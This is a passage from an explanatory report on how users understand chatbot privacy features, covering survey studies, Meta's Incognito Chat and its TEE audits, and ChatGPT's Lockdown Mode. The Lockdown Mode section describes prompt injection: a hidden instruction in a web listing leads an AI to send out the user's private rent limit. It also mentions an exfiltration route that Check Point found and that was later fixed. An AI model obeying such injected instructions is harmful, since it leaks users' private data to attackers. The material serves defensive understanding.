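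The model's published coefficients allow a rough check. The estimates below are for a white participant who imagined talking about anxiety and had average comfort with confiding in chatbots. They assume that the comfort score is standardized, as the paper describes. The remaining participants would report no change.

| Control | More willing | Less willing | Feels more protected | Feels less protected |
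|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete conversation | 78% | 4% | 68% | 8% |
| Anonymous chat | 71% | 6% | 57% | 12% |
| Training opt-out | 52% | 13% | 35% | 25% |
| Local-only processing | 47% | 15% | 43% | 19% |

Even the lowest-rated controls raised more people's ratings than they lowered. The training opt-out came closest to doing harm, since about a quarter of people would feel less protected with it. Kwesi and colleagues think the switch alerted people to a risk they hadn't considered, that the company might train on their conversations by default. If so, some people felt less protected because they had learned about a real risk. A company could raise its ratings by hiding the switch, but its users would feel more comfortable because they knew less about that risk.

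The sample probably understood the controls better than ordinary users do. After each description, participants had to pick the correct definition from a list, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks. This removed careless respondents, but also some of the people who understood the controls least. Passing still didn't require much knowledge, since someone could correctly answer that an anonymous chat stays out of the account history and still believe that the company keeps no copy.

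Participants also rated the controls by imagining that they were using an unnamed chatbot. Of those who read about deleting conversations, 46% had done it with their own emotional chats, but only 4% of those who read about local-only processing had used it. The researchers found no sign that experience with a control affected its ratings. However, 4% is probably about six people, so an effect would have been very hard to detect for local-only processing.

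### What participants thought the controls did

The participants' written explanations are better evidence of overtrust and undertrust than their ratings. Thirty-three people were confused about local-only processing. One took it for "the option to pick up the convo on another device", another thought it was for speed, and a third thought it controlled whether the AI could use knowledge from the cloud. None of them could have credited it with its main benefit, which is that the company never receives the conversation.

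Others understood local processing but still disliked it because they expected a chatbot without cloud access to be less capable, which is a reasonable worry about a model small enough to run on a phone. The low ratings therefore reflect both misunderstanding and informed preference, in unknown proportions. Kwesi and colleagues suggest describing the result instead of the mechanism, as in "Your conversations never leave your device". They haven't tested this wording. It would be clearer, but it would be false for an app that also backs up chats or searches the web.

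Participants were unsure what "training" covered in the training opt-out. One couldn't tell whether it would affect "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others feared that their words would turn up in strangers' conversations, and some thought this could happen even after they had opted out. The fear has some basis, because language models can memorize passages from their training data, and researchers have extracted names and addresses from an early model. But the opt-out is meant to prevent this, so people who expect it to make no difference may trust it too little. Another 24 participants understood the control but objected to supplying valuable data for free.

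Participants disagreed most about accounts. In their comments, 121 said a login protects them by keeping other people out, while 110 felt safer when they couldn't be identified and thought an account exposed them. One of the 110 said they would refuse to use a chatbot with multifactor login because it could legally link the conversation to them. Both groups can be right, because they are worried about different threats. A login helps keep out what one participant called a "snoopy spouse", but it also lets a court link the chat to a name. The average rating for optional login combines these opposing views, so it describes neither group well.

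The phrase "anonymous chat" can cause similar confusion. By the study's definition, it only keeps a conversation out of the account history. The user may still be logged in, so the company can know who is typing. Kwesi and colleagues used one wording for each control, so their results can't show how much of anonymous chat's popularity came from the word "anonymous".

### Deletion is popular and poorly understood

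Participants liked deletion because it seemed to let them undo a disclosure. The study defined "delete conversation" as removing chats only from the account history, while "delete account and data" covered all stored data. Participants who noticed this difference would probably have felt safer with the second, but the ratings for protection were practically the same, and people who had read about both described them as doing similar things. This suggests that many took "delete" to mean that the conversation would no longer exist anywhere. Browser users made the same mistake when they assumed that Google had no record of a search once it had disappeared from their screen.

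Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked about deletion more directly in *Hoovered up as a data point*, a British survey of 211 people who used chatbots at least monthly. They showed participants mock-ups of privacy features and asked what they expected each one to do. Many thought that a model could later unlearn their information. Deleting a chat removes the company's stored copy, and opting out keeps the chat out of later training, but neither removes what a model has already learned. Retraining a model from scratch for every request would cost far too much, and no company was using selective unlearning at scale when the survey was published.

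Opting out therefore gives people the protection they expect if they do it before typing anything sensitive, but much less if they do it a year later, after reading a worrying article. Only 7% of the British participants had opted out.

Memory has a similar timing problem. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* examined the conversation histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of its memory entries without being asked. The researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed some indirect requests, but the figure is so high that this would not much affect the conclusion. A user who turns memory off after a difficult conversation may not realize that the chatbot has already stored part of it.

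### Which studies test knowledge

Much of the research on chatbot privacy records what people feel, which is easier to measure than what they know. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that the conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their personal finances. They may have misjudged the risk, or judged it correctly and decided that the answer was worth it. The survey can't show which, because it didn't test whether they knew who could read their chats.

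Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 American users whether they felt well informed about chatbots' privacy measures. This question has the same limitation, because a user who is badly wrong about them could still confidently answer "yes".

Interviews can reveal false beliefs that a survey's designers never thought to ask about. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi and colleagues in 2024 interviewed 21 Americans who used chatbots for their mental health. Seven believed that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected these conversations. HIPAA applies to certain healthcare organizations and their business partners, and most chatbot companies are neither. One woman had always signed confidentiality documents with her therapists and assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked to accept contained something similar. Another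 participant said he would expect chatbots to follow the same laws because health information is sensitive wherever it goes. This is partly a view about what the law should be, so a yes-or-no question about HIPAA might misclassify him.

The sample is too small to estimate how common this belief is. The belief also concerns ordinary chats, and the study didn't compare it with beliefs about a private mode. Someone who already thinks medical confidentiality covers a chatbot could easily read "incognito" as confirmation.

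| Study | Participants | What it measured | Does it test knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwesi and colleagues, 2026 | 354 Americans | Ratings of nine controls, with written reasons | Only whether people recognize a one-sentence definition |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 people in the UK | Behavior, concerns and expectations of privacy features | Yes, for deletion, retention and the training opt-out |
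| Kwesi and colleagues, 2025 | 21 Americans | Open-ended interviews | Partly, through beliefs about the law and data handling |
| Tran and colleagues | 300 Americans | Attitudes and reported use | No |
| Gumusel and colleagues | 267 Americans | Attitudes and reported habits | No |

None of the five appears to have asked users, for each party separately, whether that party could still see a conversation held in a named mode such as temporary chat. Wu and colleagues did this for private browsing in 2018.

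### What students did with a privacy panel

Surveys also can't show whether people use what they know while busy with another task. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use a replica of ChatGPT to summarize emails, search contracts and draft messages. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

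In the first session, eight of the ten students pasted in most of the sensitive details and gave no sign of having thought about them. One left some out but later stopped doing so, and one hardly used the chatbot. Nobody opened the privacy settings. But the students knew more about protecting their privacy than this behavior suggests. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a second paper on the same students, reports that all ten had written, at least a week earlier, that users could keep sensitive information out of a chat, and that three had mentioned temporary chats.

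In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal detail. It listed the details it detected, offered to mask them, and linked to the settings for training and memory. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three masked everything listed, five masked some of it, and one sent it all unchanged.

The researchers had designed the panel to ignore some sensitive information, including financial details. A note told students that the list might be incomplete. Only one student looked for what the panel had missed. Four others noticed missed details, such as a bank account number, or realized there might be some, but left them in. Two of those four later praised the note, though it hadn't changed what they sent.

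Three students also thought at first that the panel had already masked the details it listed. This overtrust is particularly risky because they could have pressed "send" believing the details were masked.

Five students used at least one of the two settings after the panel pointed them out. One woman said she would opt out of training, then read ChatGPT's description of the setting and decided to stay in. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues note that the description stressed the benefits of sharing and did not immediately mention privacy risks. One man turned off both training and memory and then stopped masking anything. He reasoned that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise not to train on his chats. This was sensible if training was his only worry, but the social security numbers in his chats still went to the company's servers.

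He and another student also seemed unsure what turning off memory would do. Part of this confusion came from the replica, which forgot earlier messages in the same conversation when memory was off. In the real ChatGPT, memory carries information between conversations, so a student who expected the current conversation to stay intact understood the product better.

Ten students working with invented documents are weak evidence of how common any of this is. They may have cared as little about a fictional tenant's details as the role players in the bank study did about a fictional doctor's password. The panel also always came in the second session, when the students had had more practice. Still, the contrast between their survey answers and what they pasted suggests that a user can know about temporary chats and never think of opening one.

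### People who think nothing works

In the 2026 ratings study, 59 of the 354 participants, or about one in six, thought no privacy control gives meaningful protection. One said of deleting chats, "The only protection here is protecting your AI girlfriend from your wife". Another wrote that deleting a Facebook account doesn't make Facebook delete its copy of the data.

This is fairly accurate for a deleted or unsaved chat, since the company may still hold a copy. It becomes undertrust when people conclude that the company never deletes its copy or that a shorter retention period makes no difference.

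A larger group, 121 people, doubted that the controls would work as promised. Most of them couldn't check, but such doubts have sometimes been right. Under the court's preservation order in 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats that users had asked it to delete. In the same study, 116 participants said that controls make it possible to be more honest with a chatbot. Forty people said both, so they would say more while doubting that the control protected them. Experiments outside chatbots have tested whether people actually disclose more when they have more control.

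In the interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care*, people who knew a good deal about how chatbot companies use data were not consistently more worried or more protective of their data than the others. Their options for protecting it depended heavily on the tools the company gave them.

Resignation can also lead users to behave in opposite ways. One participant in the 2026 study shared only what they would be comfortable with everyone on the planet knowing. In the 2024 interviews, five of the 21 participants thought it was pointless to protect their data and didn't try. One of them said he couldn't stop the data collection, so he "might as well jump on the bandwagon". He and the 2026 participant would both give a private mode a low rating for protection, but only he would tell the chatbot everything.

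## Meta's Incognito Chat: explaining protection that users cannot see

On May 13, 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode that lets people ask the Meta AI chatbot questions that Meta says it can't read. The mode works in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, though Meta was still rolling it out in mid-August, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

Meta promised in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". The post said that makers of other apps with incognito modes can still see the questions and answers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, likened the mode to end-to-end encryption and called it the first major AI product that keeps no log of conversations on servers (MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026)).

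The comparison with encryption is only partly right, because a computer in Meta's infrastructure has to decrypt the question before the AI model can answer it. Meta promises that nobody, including its own engineers, can see what that computer is processing.

### How a question reaches the model

Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system that Meta first built for tasks such as summarizing unread WhatsApp messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes how the system works.

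The app first gets an anonymous credential, a token that proves a request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. If Meta could give one person a specially marked token, it could recognize them later. To prevent this, the app checks its tokens against keys distributed by Fastly, an outside company. The user relies on Fastly to give everyone the same keys.

The app then contacts Meta through a relay, which Fastly also runs. The relay receives the user's IP address but can't read the request. It removes the address and passes the request to Meta, whose servers choose a machine without information about who sent it. The user has to trust the two companies not to combine what they know. With some features, the phone bypasses the relay for later messages and sends them straight to the chosen machine, so Meta may see the IP address. The white paper doesn't specify which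 features do this.

Incognito Chat runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). An AMD processor encrypts its working memory with keys that are not accessible to the rest of the server, so an engineer with full control of the server should see only scrambled data. An NVIDIA graphics chip runs the AI model. Users must rely on AMD and NVIDIA having designed and built the chips properly. Meta treats attacks involving collusion with its chip suppliers as outside the scope of its defenses.

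Before the phone sends the question, it checks what software the machine is running, a process called attestation. When the machine starts up, its AMD processor computes a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The processor later signs a report containing the fingerprint with a key unique to that chip. The report must also include a random number that the phone has just sent, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report. Meta writes the WhatsApp app that carries out these checks, so the user still relies on Meta at this step.

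A fingerprint shows which program is running, but not whether that program keeps messages private. Meta therefore submits the fingerprints of its approved software to a log kept by the internet company Cloudflare, and the phone won't connect without Cloudflare's signature. Meta could still approve a program that copies messages, but the log would contain a public record of that program. This helps only if Cloudflare keeps the log honestly and outside researchers inspect the programs. Meta says it will release them to "eligible researchers", but it keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private. The log also lacks a Merkle tree, a data structure that would make changes to old entries easy to detect.

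The machine encrypts its answer for the phone and keeps no copy. It doesn't store the conversation between turns, so the phone resends the earlier messages with each new question. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session. The user relies on the program to discard what it has read, which is why the attestation and the log matter so much.

### What the auditors found

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Private Processing before Meta launched it. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. The review covered message summaries and predates Incognito Chat.

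One of the flaws undermined attestation because the system loaded some configuration files after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to load code that recorded every message, and the phone's check would still have passed. Another flaw was that the reports contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have kept presenting its old report and collected messages from anyone who connected.

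Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partially before launch. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that TEEs can support private AI features, but "only with rigorous attention to implementation details". It attributes the flaws, including eight serious ways around the design, to how Meta built the system rather than to the idea of a TEE. Meta also hired NCC Group in January 2025, whose *Public Report* (2025) covers message summaries as well.

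Meta can reduce some hardware risks but not remove them. AMD doesn't promise protection against certain side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as a program's use of shared memory. The memory on the NVIDIA chip is unencrypted, and so are the links between chips when a model needs several of them. Meta defends those links partly by arguing that they are very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap them. In its April 2025 announcement of Private Processing, Meta acknowledged that researchers had repeatedly found ways to bypass TEEs' protections.

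An audit also goes out of date. Meta now releases a new version of the machine's base software every week, so the version that Trail of Bits examined was replaced long ago. The public log is supposed to let outsiders keep checking the software.

### A public log that hardly moved

In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon reported that the log showed little sign of use. Meta divides the log into sections called namespaces, each for one kind of component. Each namespace has a counter, the epoch, that goes up by one whenever Cloudflare signs a new entry. According to TechRepublic, Secorizon examined 40 namespaces and found that 30 were still at their initial epoch and nobody had initialized the other 10.

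A working log should show more activity than that. Meta says in the October white paper that it publishes a new list of withdrawn components every three hours, which would advance that counter about eight times a day.

The finding doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, as TechRepublic points out, or that phones connected to unapproved software. A phone checks Cloudflare's signature, and it might receive a valid one even if outsiders can't find a matching entry. But then outsiders couldn't use the log to notice a bad program, which is its main purpose. The white paper lists only 12 namespaces for the current service, so Secorizon's 40 presumably included others, perhaps for testing. That could be an innocent explanation for the idle counters, but only if the active ones were somewhere else.

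It's unclear whether the counters have moved since. Meta's October white paper still describes Cloudflare's signature as a required check and says anyone can look up the latest epochs. WhatsApp users can also export a report of their own Private Processing requests that includes the signature and epoch. They have to turn these reports on first, and few people would know what to look for.

### What Incognito Chat leaves exposed

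The following table assumes that the system works as Meta describes.

| Who or what the user might worry about | What remains in Incognito Chat |
|---|---|
| Another user of the device | Messages disappear by default, but screenshots and copied text stay |
| Meta | It can't read the conversation, but it may see the IP address and the text of web searches |
| Search companies | They receive search queries without the user's identity |
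| An employer | Monitoring software on a work phone can still record the screen |
| A court | Meta has no stored conversation to hand over, but the phone may hold screenshots |
| An attacker | Malware on the phone can read the chat, and a flaw in the TEE could expose it |
| The model's own errors | Unchanged |

Web searches are the least obvious entry. When a question needs current information, the model in the TEE writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta's example is someone asking an AI chat for the latest news or a sports score, so this probably applies to Incognito Chat. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five per prompt. Users can see the queries and turn web search off. But "miscarriage symptoms at nine weeks" fits within that limit, and someone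 who has read that not even Meta can see the conversation wouldn't expect Meta's servers to handle that phrase.

Users also have to infer some of the mode's benefits. TechRepublic notes that Meta's launch post doesn't separately state whether the company trains its models on these chats. If Meta can't read them, it presumably can't train on them, but it could easily have told users so.

The privacy also makes harmful answers harder to investigate. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinize an AI system when even the company can't see what users asked. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat and investigate it. In Private Processing, a filter inside the TEE can classify a message, but Meta has designed the system so that its staff can't infer the result, even from the amount of data sent to the filter. The filter might stop a dangerous answer,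 but if it fails, nobody at Meta can open the conversation to find out why. A user who receives harmful advice may have no record of it either. Many people would accept this in exchange for privacy, but the phrase "completely private" doesn't make the exchange clear.

### A name that undersells and a slogan that oversells

Meta borrowed the word "incognito" from browsers, where users often think it protects them more than it does. In Meta's chat, the word may instead lead users to expect too little protection. Someone who has learned from Chrome's newer warning that Incognito doesn't stop Google from collecting data could reasonably assume the same about Meta, and ask a different chatbot a sensitive question even though it keeps a copy. A user who never understood browser Incognito, and thinks the word means hidden from the company too, would have a more accurate idea of Meta's version.

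The shared name could also mislead people about other products. A user who learns from Meta that "incognito" means even the company can't read the chat might expect the same from Claude's incognito chats, which Anthropic's servers process in readable form. Meta's launch post draws this contrast with its competitors, though Meta had an obvious commercial reason to do so.

"Completely private", by contrast, overstates the protection, since it leaves out web searches, IP addresses and anything that happens on the phone. TechRepublic advises businesses to treat the mode as one privacy control, not a blanket guarantee. A more accurate slogan might be something like "Meta can't read your chat, but it may see your web searches", which also names Meta, the party users are most likely to wonder about.

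### Twelve explanations of a TEE

Research on how to explain TEEs to ordinary people began before Incognito Chat. McCall and colleagues collected 36 existing explanations from technology companies, news sites, forums and elsewhere. Most were written for technical readers. Twenty-three mentioned hardware and 23 mentioned isolation from the rest of the computer, but only eight mentioned that a TEE guards against an untrusted operating system or device.

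The researchers used these to build 12 short explanations. Each began by describing a TEE as protected hardware, as something trusted, or in vague terms. A second sentence explained isolation in either technical or plain language. Half added a third sentence, which said that a TEE protects data even when other software on the computer is malicious.

The researchers ran two online surveys of American adults between January and May 2024, with 469 people in the first and 497 in the second. Participants imagined joining a medical study and buying a smart home device, each of which would store their personal data in the cloud, protected by a TEE. The researchers chose at random whether each project involved AI. Participants rated how willing they would be to take part or buy and how safe they thought their data would be, then answered true-or-false questions. About 7% had heard of TEEs before.

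Plain language and a named threat helped most. Adding the sentence about malicious software made the odds of correctly answering the question about that threat 2.7 to 3.7 times as high in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, a smart home device without AI, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Plain language made the odds of knowing who could access the data 8.5 times as high in the medical scenario without AI, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from about 2 to 57. The gains in the other scenarios weren't statistically significant.

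These gains are narrower than they sound. The people who did better on malicious software had just read a sentence that gave them the answer. They did worse when they had to work something out:

| Questions in the first survey | Answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Five questions about what a TEE does | 86.5% |
| Five questions about what it doesn't do | 71.5% |
| The project's own team can access the data | 87.2% |
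| The team could steal the data for personal gain | 57.2% |

The last two rows show the problem best. Nearly everyone knew that the team had access, but many didn't conclude that someone on the team could abuse it. McCall and colleagues can't tell whether limits are harder to grasp than protections or whether the questions about limits required more inference. Some participants also believed that a TEE guarantees correct results. This mistake would be serious with a chatbot, because a TEE doesn't prevent the chatbot from giving a wrong medical answer.

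For the second survey, the researchers wrote a page answering questions that participants had asked in the first, such as how anyone knows that a TEE is working correctly. People who had this page learned its contents but tended to do worse on whether the team could steal the data. In the medical scenario without AI, people who had to look at the page for a minute had about a third of the odds (0.36) of getting this right that people without the page had. More information about how the protection worked apparently made some people trust it too much, as a few of the short encryption messages may have done.

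### Why willingness hardly moved

Explaining the TEE better didn't make people much more willing to use the products. In the first survey, 20% to 22.4% of people were definitely willing and 50.4% to 55.7% were maybe willing, depending on the scenario. The wording of the explanation made no significant difference. Everyone in that survey read an explanation, so it could only compare wordings. The second survey included people who hadn't read one, and willingness still didn't change significantly.

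The results show more sign of an effect on feeling safe than the paper's summary suggests. In the second survey, 80.3% of people with some information about TEEs said that the TEE made their data feel definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those without any. Ratings of the data's overall safety didn't rise significantly, but 19 of the 20 estimates for the explanations and the extra page were in the direction of feeling safer. There may be a modest effect that the survey couldn't confirm with only about 250 people per scenario. The estimates for willingness were mixed, with some positive and some negative.

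Participants' comments help explain why feeling better about the TEE didn't make them feel better about the product. They worried about past data breaches, future uses of their data and the people running the project, which a TEE does not resolve. Some disliked the TEE's name, and one person doubted the data's security "especially with the words 'trusted environment'".

An earlier study, Musale and Lee's *Trust TEE?* (2023), had found more comfort than the later surveys did. As McCall and colleagues describe it, people may be more comfortable with smart home devices collecting their data if a TEE in the cloud protects it, especially if they understand what a TEE is. Musale and Lee asked about specific conditions, such as whether the device notifies people that it is collecting data, while the later surveys asked for an overall judgment. Musale and Lee also measured understanding with only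 three true-or-false questions. People who answered those correctly may also have differed in other ways, such as being more at ease with technology, so their greater comfort needn't have come from understanding TEEs. McCall and colleagues suggest repeating the earlier study with their own best explanations.

Neither study asked about a chatbot, which could matter. In the medical scenario, a research team could legitimately read the data, so participants had a good reason to remain wary. In Incognito Chat, the TEE is meant to shut out Meta, the party that people worry about most. "Not even Meta" is also plain and names a specific threat, like the wording that worked best in the surveys, so it might persuade more people than the explanations in the study did. The same evidence suggests that readers would learn that Meta can't read the chat but would have to infer the rest, including the risks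 from web searches and the model's mistakes.

McCall and colleagues conclude that decisions about TEEs are best left to experts. This makes sense when an engineer is choosing how to protect a database. But users of a private chat still have to decide what to type, and for that they need to know who can obtain their messages, not how attestation works.

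## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode deals with attackers who trick the chatbot into giving away private data, whereas Meta built Incognito Chat to keep itself out of its users' conversations. OpenAI explains Lockdown Mode's limits in detail on a help page, but users can turn the mode on without opening that page.

### How a hidden instruction takes data out

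OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an AI to research apartments. An attacker has put a prompt injection in one of the listings, an instruction that tells the AI to pick that apartment no matter what the user wants. If the AI obeys, the user gets a bad recommendation but loses no data.

Suppose the user has also told the AI the highest rent she can afford, and the hidden text includes an instruction to send that figure to the landlord's website. If the AI complies, the landlord learns how much to charge. This is data exfiltration, and the same method could be used to steal a bank statement.

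The theft needs three conditions, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. In the example, these are the rent limit, the listing and the web connection. If any one of them is missing, the landlord doesn't learn the rent limit.

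Hidden instructions do occur outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) documents about 15,300 of them on live websites, some in parts of the page that visitors don't see. The count doesn't show how many of them an AI followed. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen many attackers adopt the technique.

People are a weak defense against injected instructions, even when they read the text that contains them. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a small group that included six computer scientists and four electrical engineers reviewed the introductory notes of software projects, some of which contained injected instructions. The researchers asked them to look for unclear sentences, not attacks, and few noticed the instructions. In 6.6% of responses, the reader sensed something inappropriate or dangerous but didn't identify the instruction.

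### What Lockdown Mode switches off

Lockdown Mode targets the third condition, a way for data to get out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for ChatGPT's enterprise, education, healthcare and teacher plans. The post said the mode was meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most people didn't need it. On June 4, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. Many of these users have no security team to explain what the mode does.

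OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists the restrictions:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT can read only stored copies of pages, and search results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Code that ChatGPT writes there can't use the network |
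| Files | ChatGPT can't download files to analyze, but it can work on files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal accounts | No live access to outside services, and no changes made in them, where these conflict with the mode's protections |

In the apartment example, ChatGPT could still read the hidden sentence in a stored copy of the listing and might still recommend the wrong apartment. But it would have no live connection to send the landlord's website what the user can afford. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to its coding assistant Codex, likewise says users should still treat Codex's stored search results as untrusted.

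OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning the software blocks a connection regardless of the model's output. This matters because a prompt injection misleads the model and could also mislead a second model monitoring for theft. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the mode "looks really good to me" for this reason. He considers the route by which data leaves by far the easiest of the three conditions to restrict without making the product much less useful.

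Willison also concluded that if ChatGPT needs a Lockdown Mode, its default settings presumably don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI has other defenses in ordinary chats, including automated monitors and training models to ignore injected instructions, but it calls resistance to such attacks a "hard, open problem".

### A detailed page behind a one-word name

The help page is a good example of a scope statement. It distinguishes between instructions arriving and data leaving, and it identifies features the mode doesn't affect. OpenAI also lists three ways data might still escape: apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and undiscovered techniques.

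A user turns the mode on by opening Settings, selecting Security, flipping a switch under "Advanced security" and confirming. The words "security", "advanced" and "lockdown" suggest strong protection, but users can't tell from them what ChatGPT has locked or against whom. The confirmation box is the only place where OpenAI can show the mode's limits to everyone who turns it on.

A search of research papers from 2026 found no user study of Lockdown Mode or the "Elevated Risk" labels. The beliefs in this table are therefore hypotheses based on the mode's name, its place in the settings and mistakes people have made about other modes.

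| A user might believe that | What could suggest it | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| **Too much trust** | | |
| Hidden instructions can't get into the chat | A lockdown keeps intruders out | They can arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong |
| No data can get out | A lockdown also keeps people in | The mode substantially reduces this risk but doesn't guarantee it |
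| OpenAI won't train on the chat | People often confuse security with privacy | Settings for training, memory and sharing stay as they were |
| The mode also covers Codex | Codex is another OpenAI product | Network access in Codex doesn't change |
| All apps at work are off | The mode restricts apps on personal accounts | The workspace's administrator decides |
| Every chat has the protection | The switch is in the account settings | Users can turn the mode off for one chat |
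| **Too little trust** | | |
| The mode is only for executives | The launch post named them | Eligible personal accounts can use it |
| The mode is useless, because injections still arrive | The help page admits that they do | It limits the ways an injection can send data out |

The mistake about training seems especially likely. Some participants in the browser experiment expected a privacy mode to help against viruses, and people could just as easily expect a security mode to protect their privacy. A user who wants to protect a conversation from attackers and also keep it out of OpenAI's training data has to use Lockdown Mode with a temporary chat or the training opt-out.

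In a workspace run by an employer or school, the administrator assigns people to Lockdown Mode and chooses which apps they keep. OpenAI advises administrators not to let ChatGPT write to an app if an attacker might see what it writes, since that text could contain private data. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though it can bring more private data within an attacker's reach. The protection Lockdown Mode gives an employee therefore depends partly on the administrator's choices.

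Letting users turn the mode off for one chat also invites mistakes. A user might do this to look up today's train times, then paste a confidential contract into the same chat an hour later. On the web, the words "LOCKDOWN MODE" appear in the text box when the mode is on. If their absence were the only sign that the mode was off, many people would probably miss it, as every customer in the bank study missed the absent padlock.

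News summaries can easily leave out the mode's limits. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, the feature "blocks all connections to the internet and external services", which is more than OpenAI promises. In about the same space, a subheading in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* includes a limit, saying that the mode shuts down ways for data to leave but "cannot stop injections from happening".

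### An exit that wasn't on the list

*ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026), a newsletter article for executives and security teams, is more critical. Brinsa likes the trade-off of fewer features for more protection and credits OpenAI with stating it plainly. But he argues that customers who accept it are entitled to that protection everywhere their data can go.

Researchers at the security company Check Point found that data could leave through a ChatGPT feature missing from OpenAI's list of restrictions. OpenAI told them on September 18 that it had fixed the problem, and they confirmed that their technique no longer worked before publishing it on November 5. The disclosures report no attacks on real customers. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to access to an "entire chat history",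 but Brinsa notes that the demonstration showed only chat messages leaking.

This case is hard to classify as either a broken mode or a residual risk. Data got out by a route that the mode should have closed, yet OpenAI had warned that newly discovered techniques might defeat it. OpenAI was honest about this, but the same warning would apply to almost any security product, and users can do little in response except keep their most sensitive material out of the chat. The list of disabled features is more useful, but readers could easily assume that it covers every route by which data can leave. Brinsa sees a pattern in this and two other ChatGPT flaws disclosed in 2026, in which the controls covered the routes that someone had thought of and the data left by another.

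His criticism is compatible with Willison's praise. Using fixed rules to block the routes by which data can leave is sound, but the protection depends on how well the developer knows those routes.

### What an "Elevated Risk" label means

OpenAI introduced the "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode. They appear on certain features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, with an exclamation mark inside a shield. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that a labeled feature introduces risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection.

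Features with the "Elevated Risk" label include Codex's network access, the setting that lets Codex run with no restrictions or requests for approval, and ChatGPT's developer mode, which lets the chatbot read from and make changes in outside tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls that mode "powerful but dangerous". OpenAI attaches the label to features and hasn't promised a warning before each risky step. A reader could expect one, though, from eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026), which described the label as a warning before dangerous actions such as opening external links.

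The label also has a legal meaning that its wording doesn't suggest. OpenAI's standard warranties for generally available services don't cover labeled features, and OpenAI tells users to turn them on only if they understand and accept the extra risks. In a comment on developer mode in the Hacker News thread *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, Willison doubted that people would meet this condition. He was confident that most people experimenting with such tools didn't fully understand prompt injection and expected them to pay little attention to the warnings, though this was an expert's guess rather than a measurement.

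In its February announcement, OpenAI said it "will remove" an "Elevated Risk" label once security advances have sufficiently reduced the risks for general use. On the current help page, it says only that it "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Under both versions OpenAI makes the decision, and neither gives a threshold that an outsider could check.

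### What users may infer from a missing label

A feature might have no label because OpenAI assessed it and found little risk, because the labels don't cover its kind of risk, or because OpenAI has removed an earlier label. Users can't tell which reason applies by looking at the feature.

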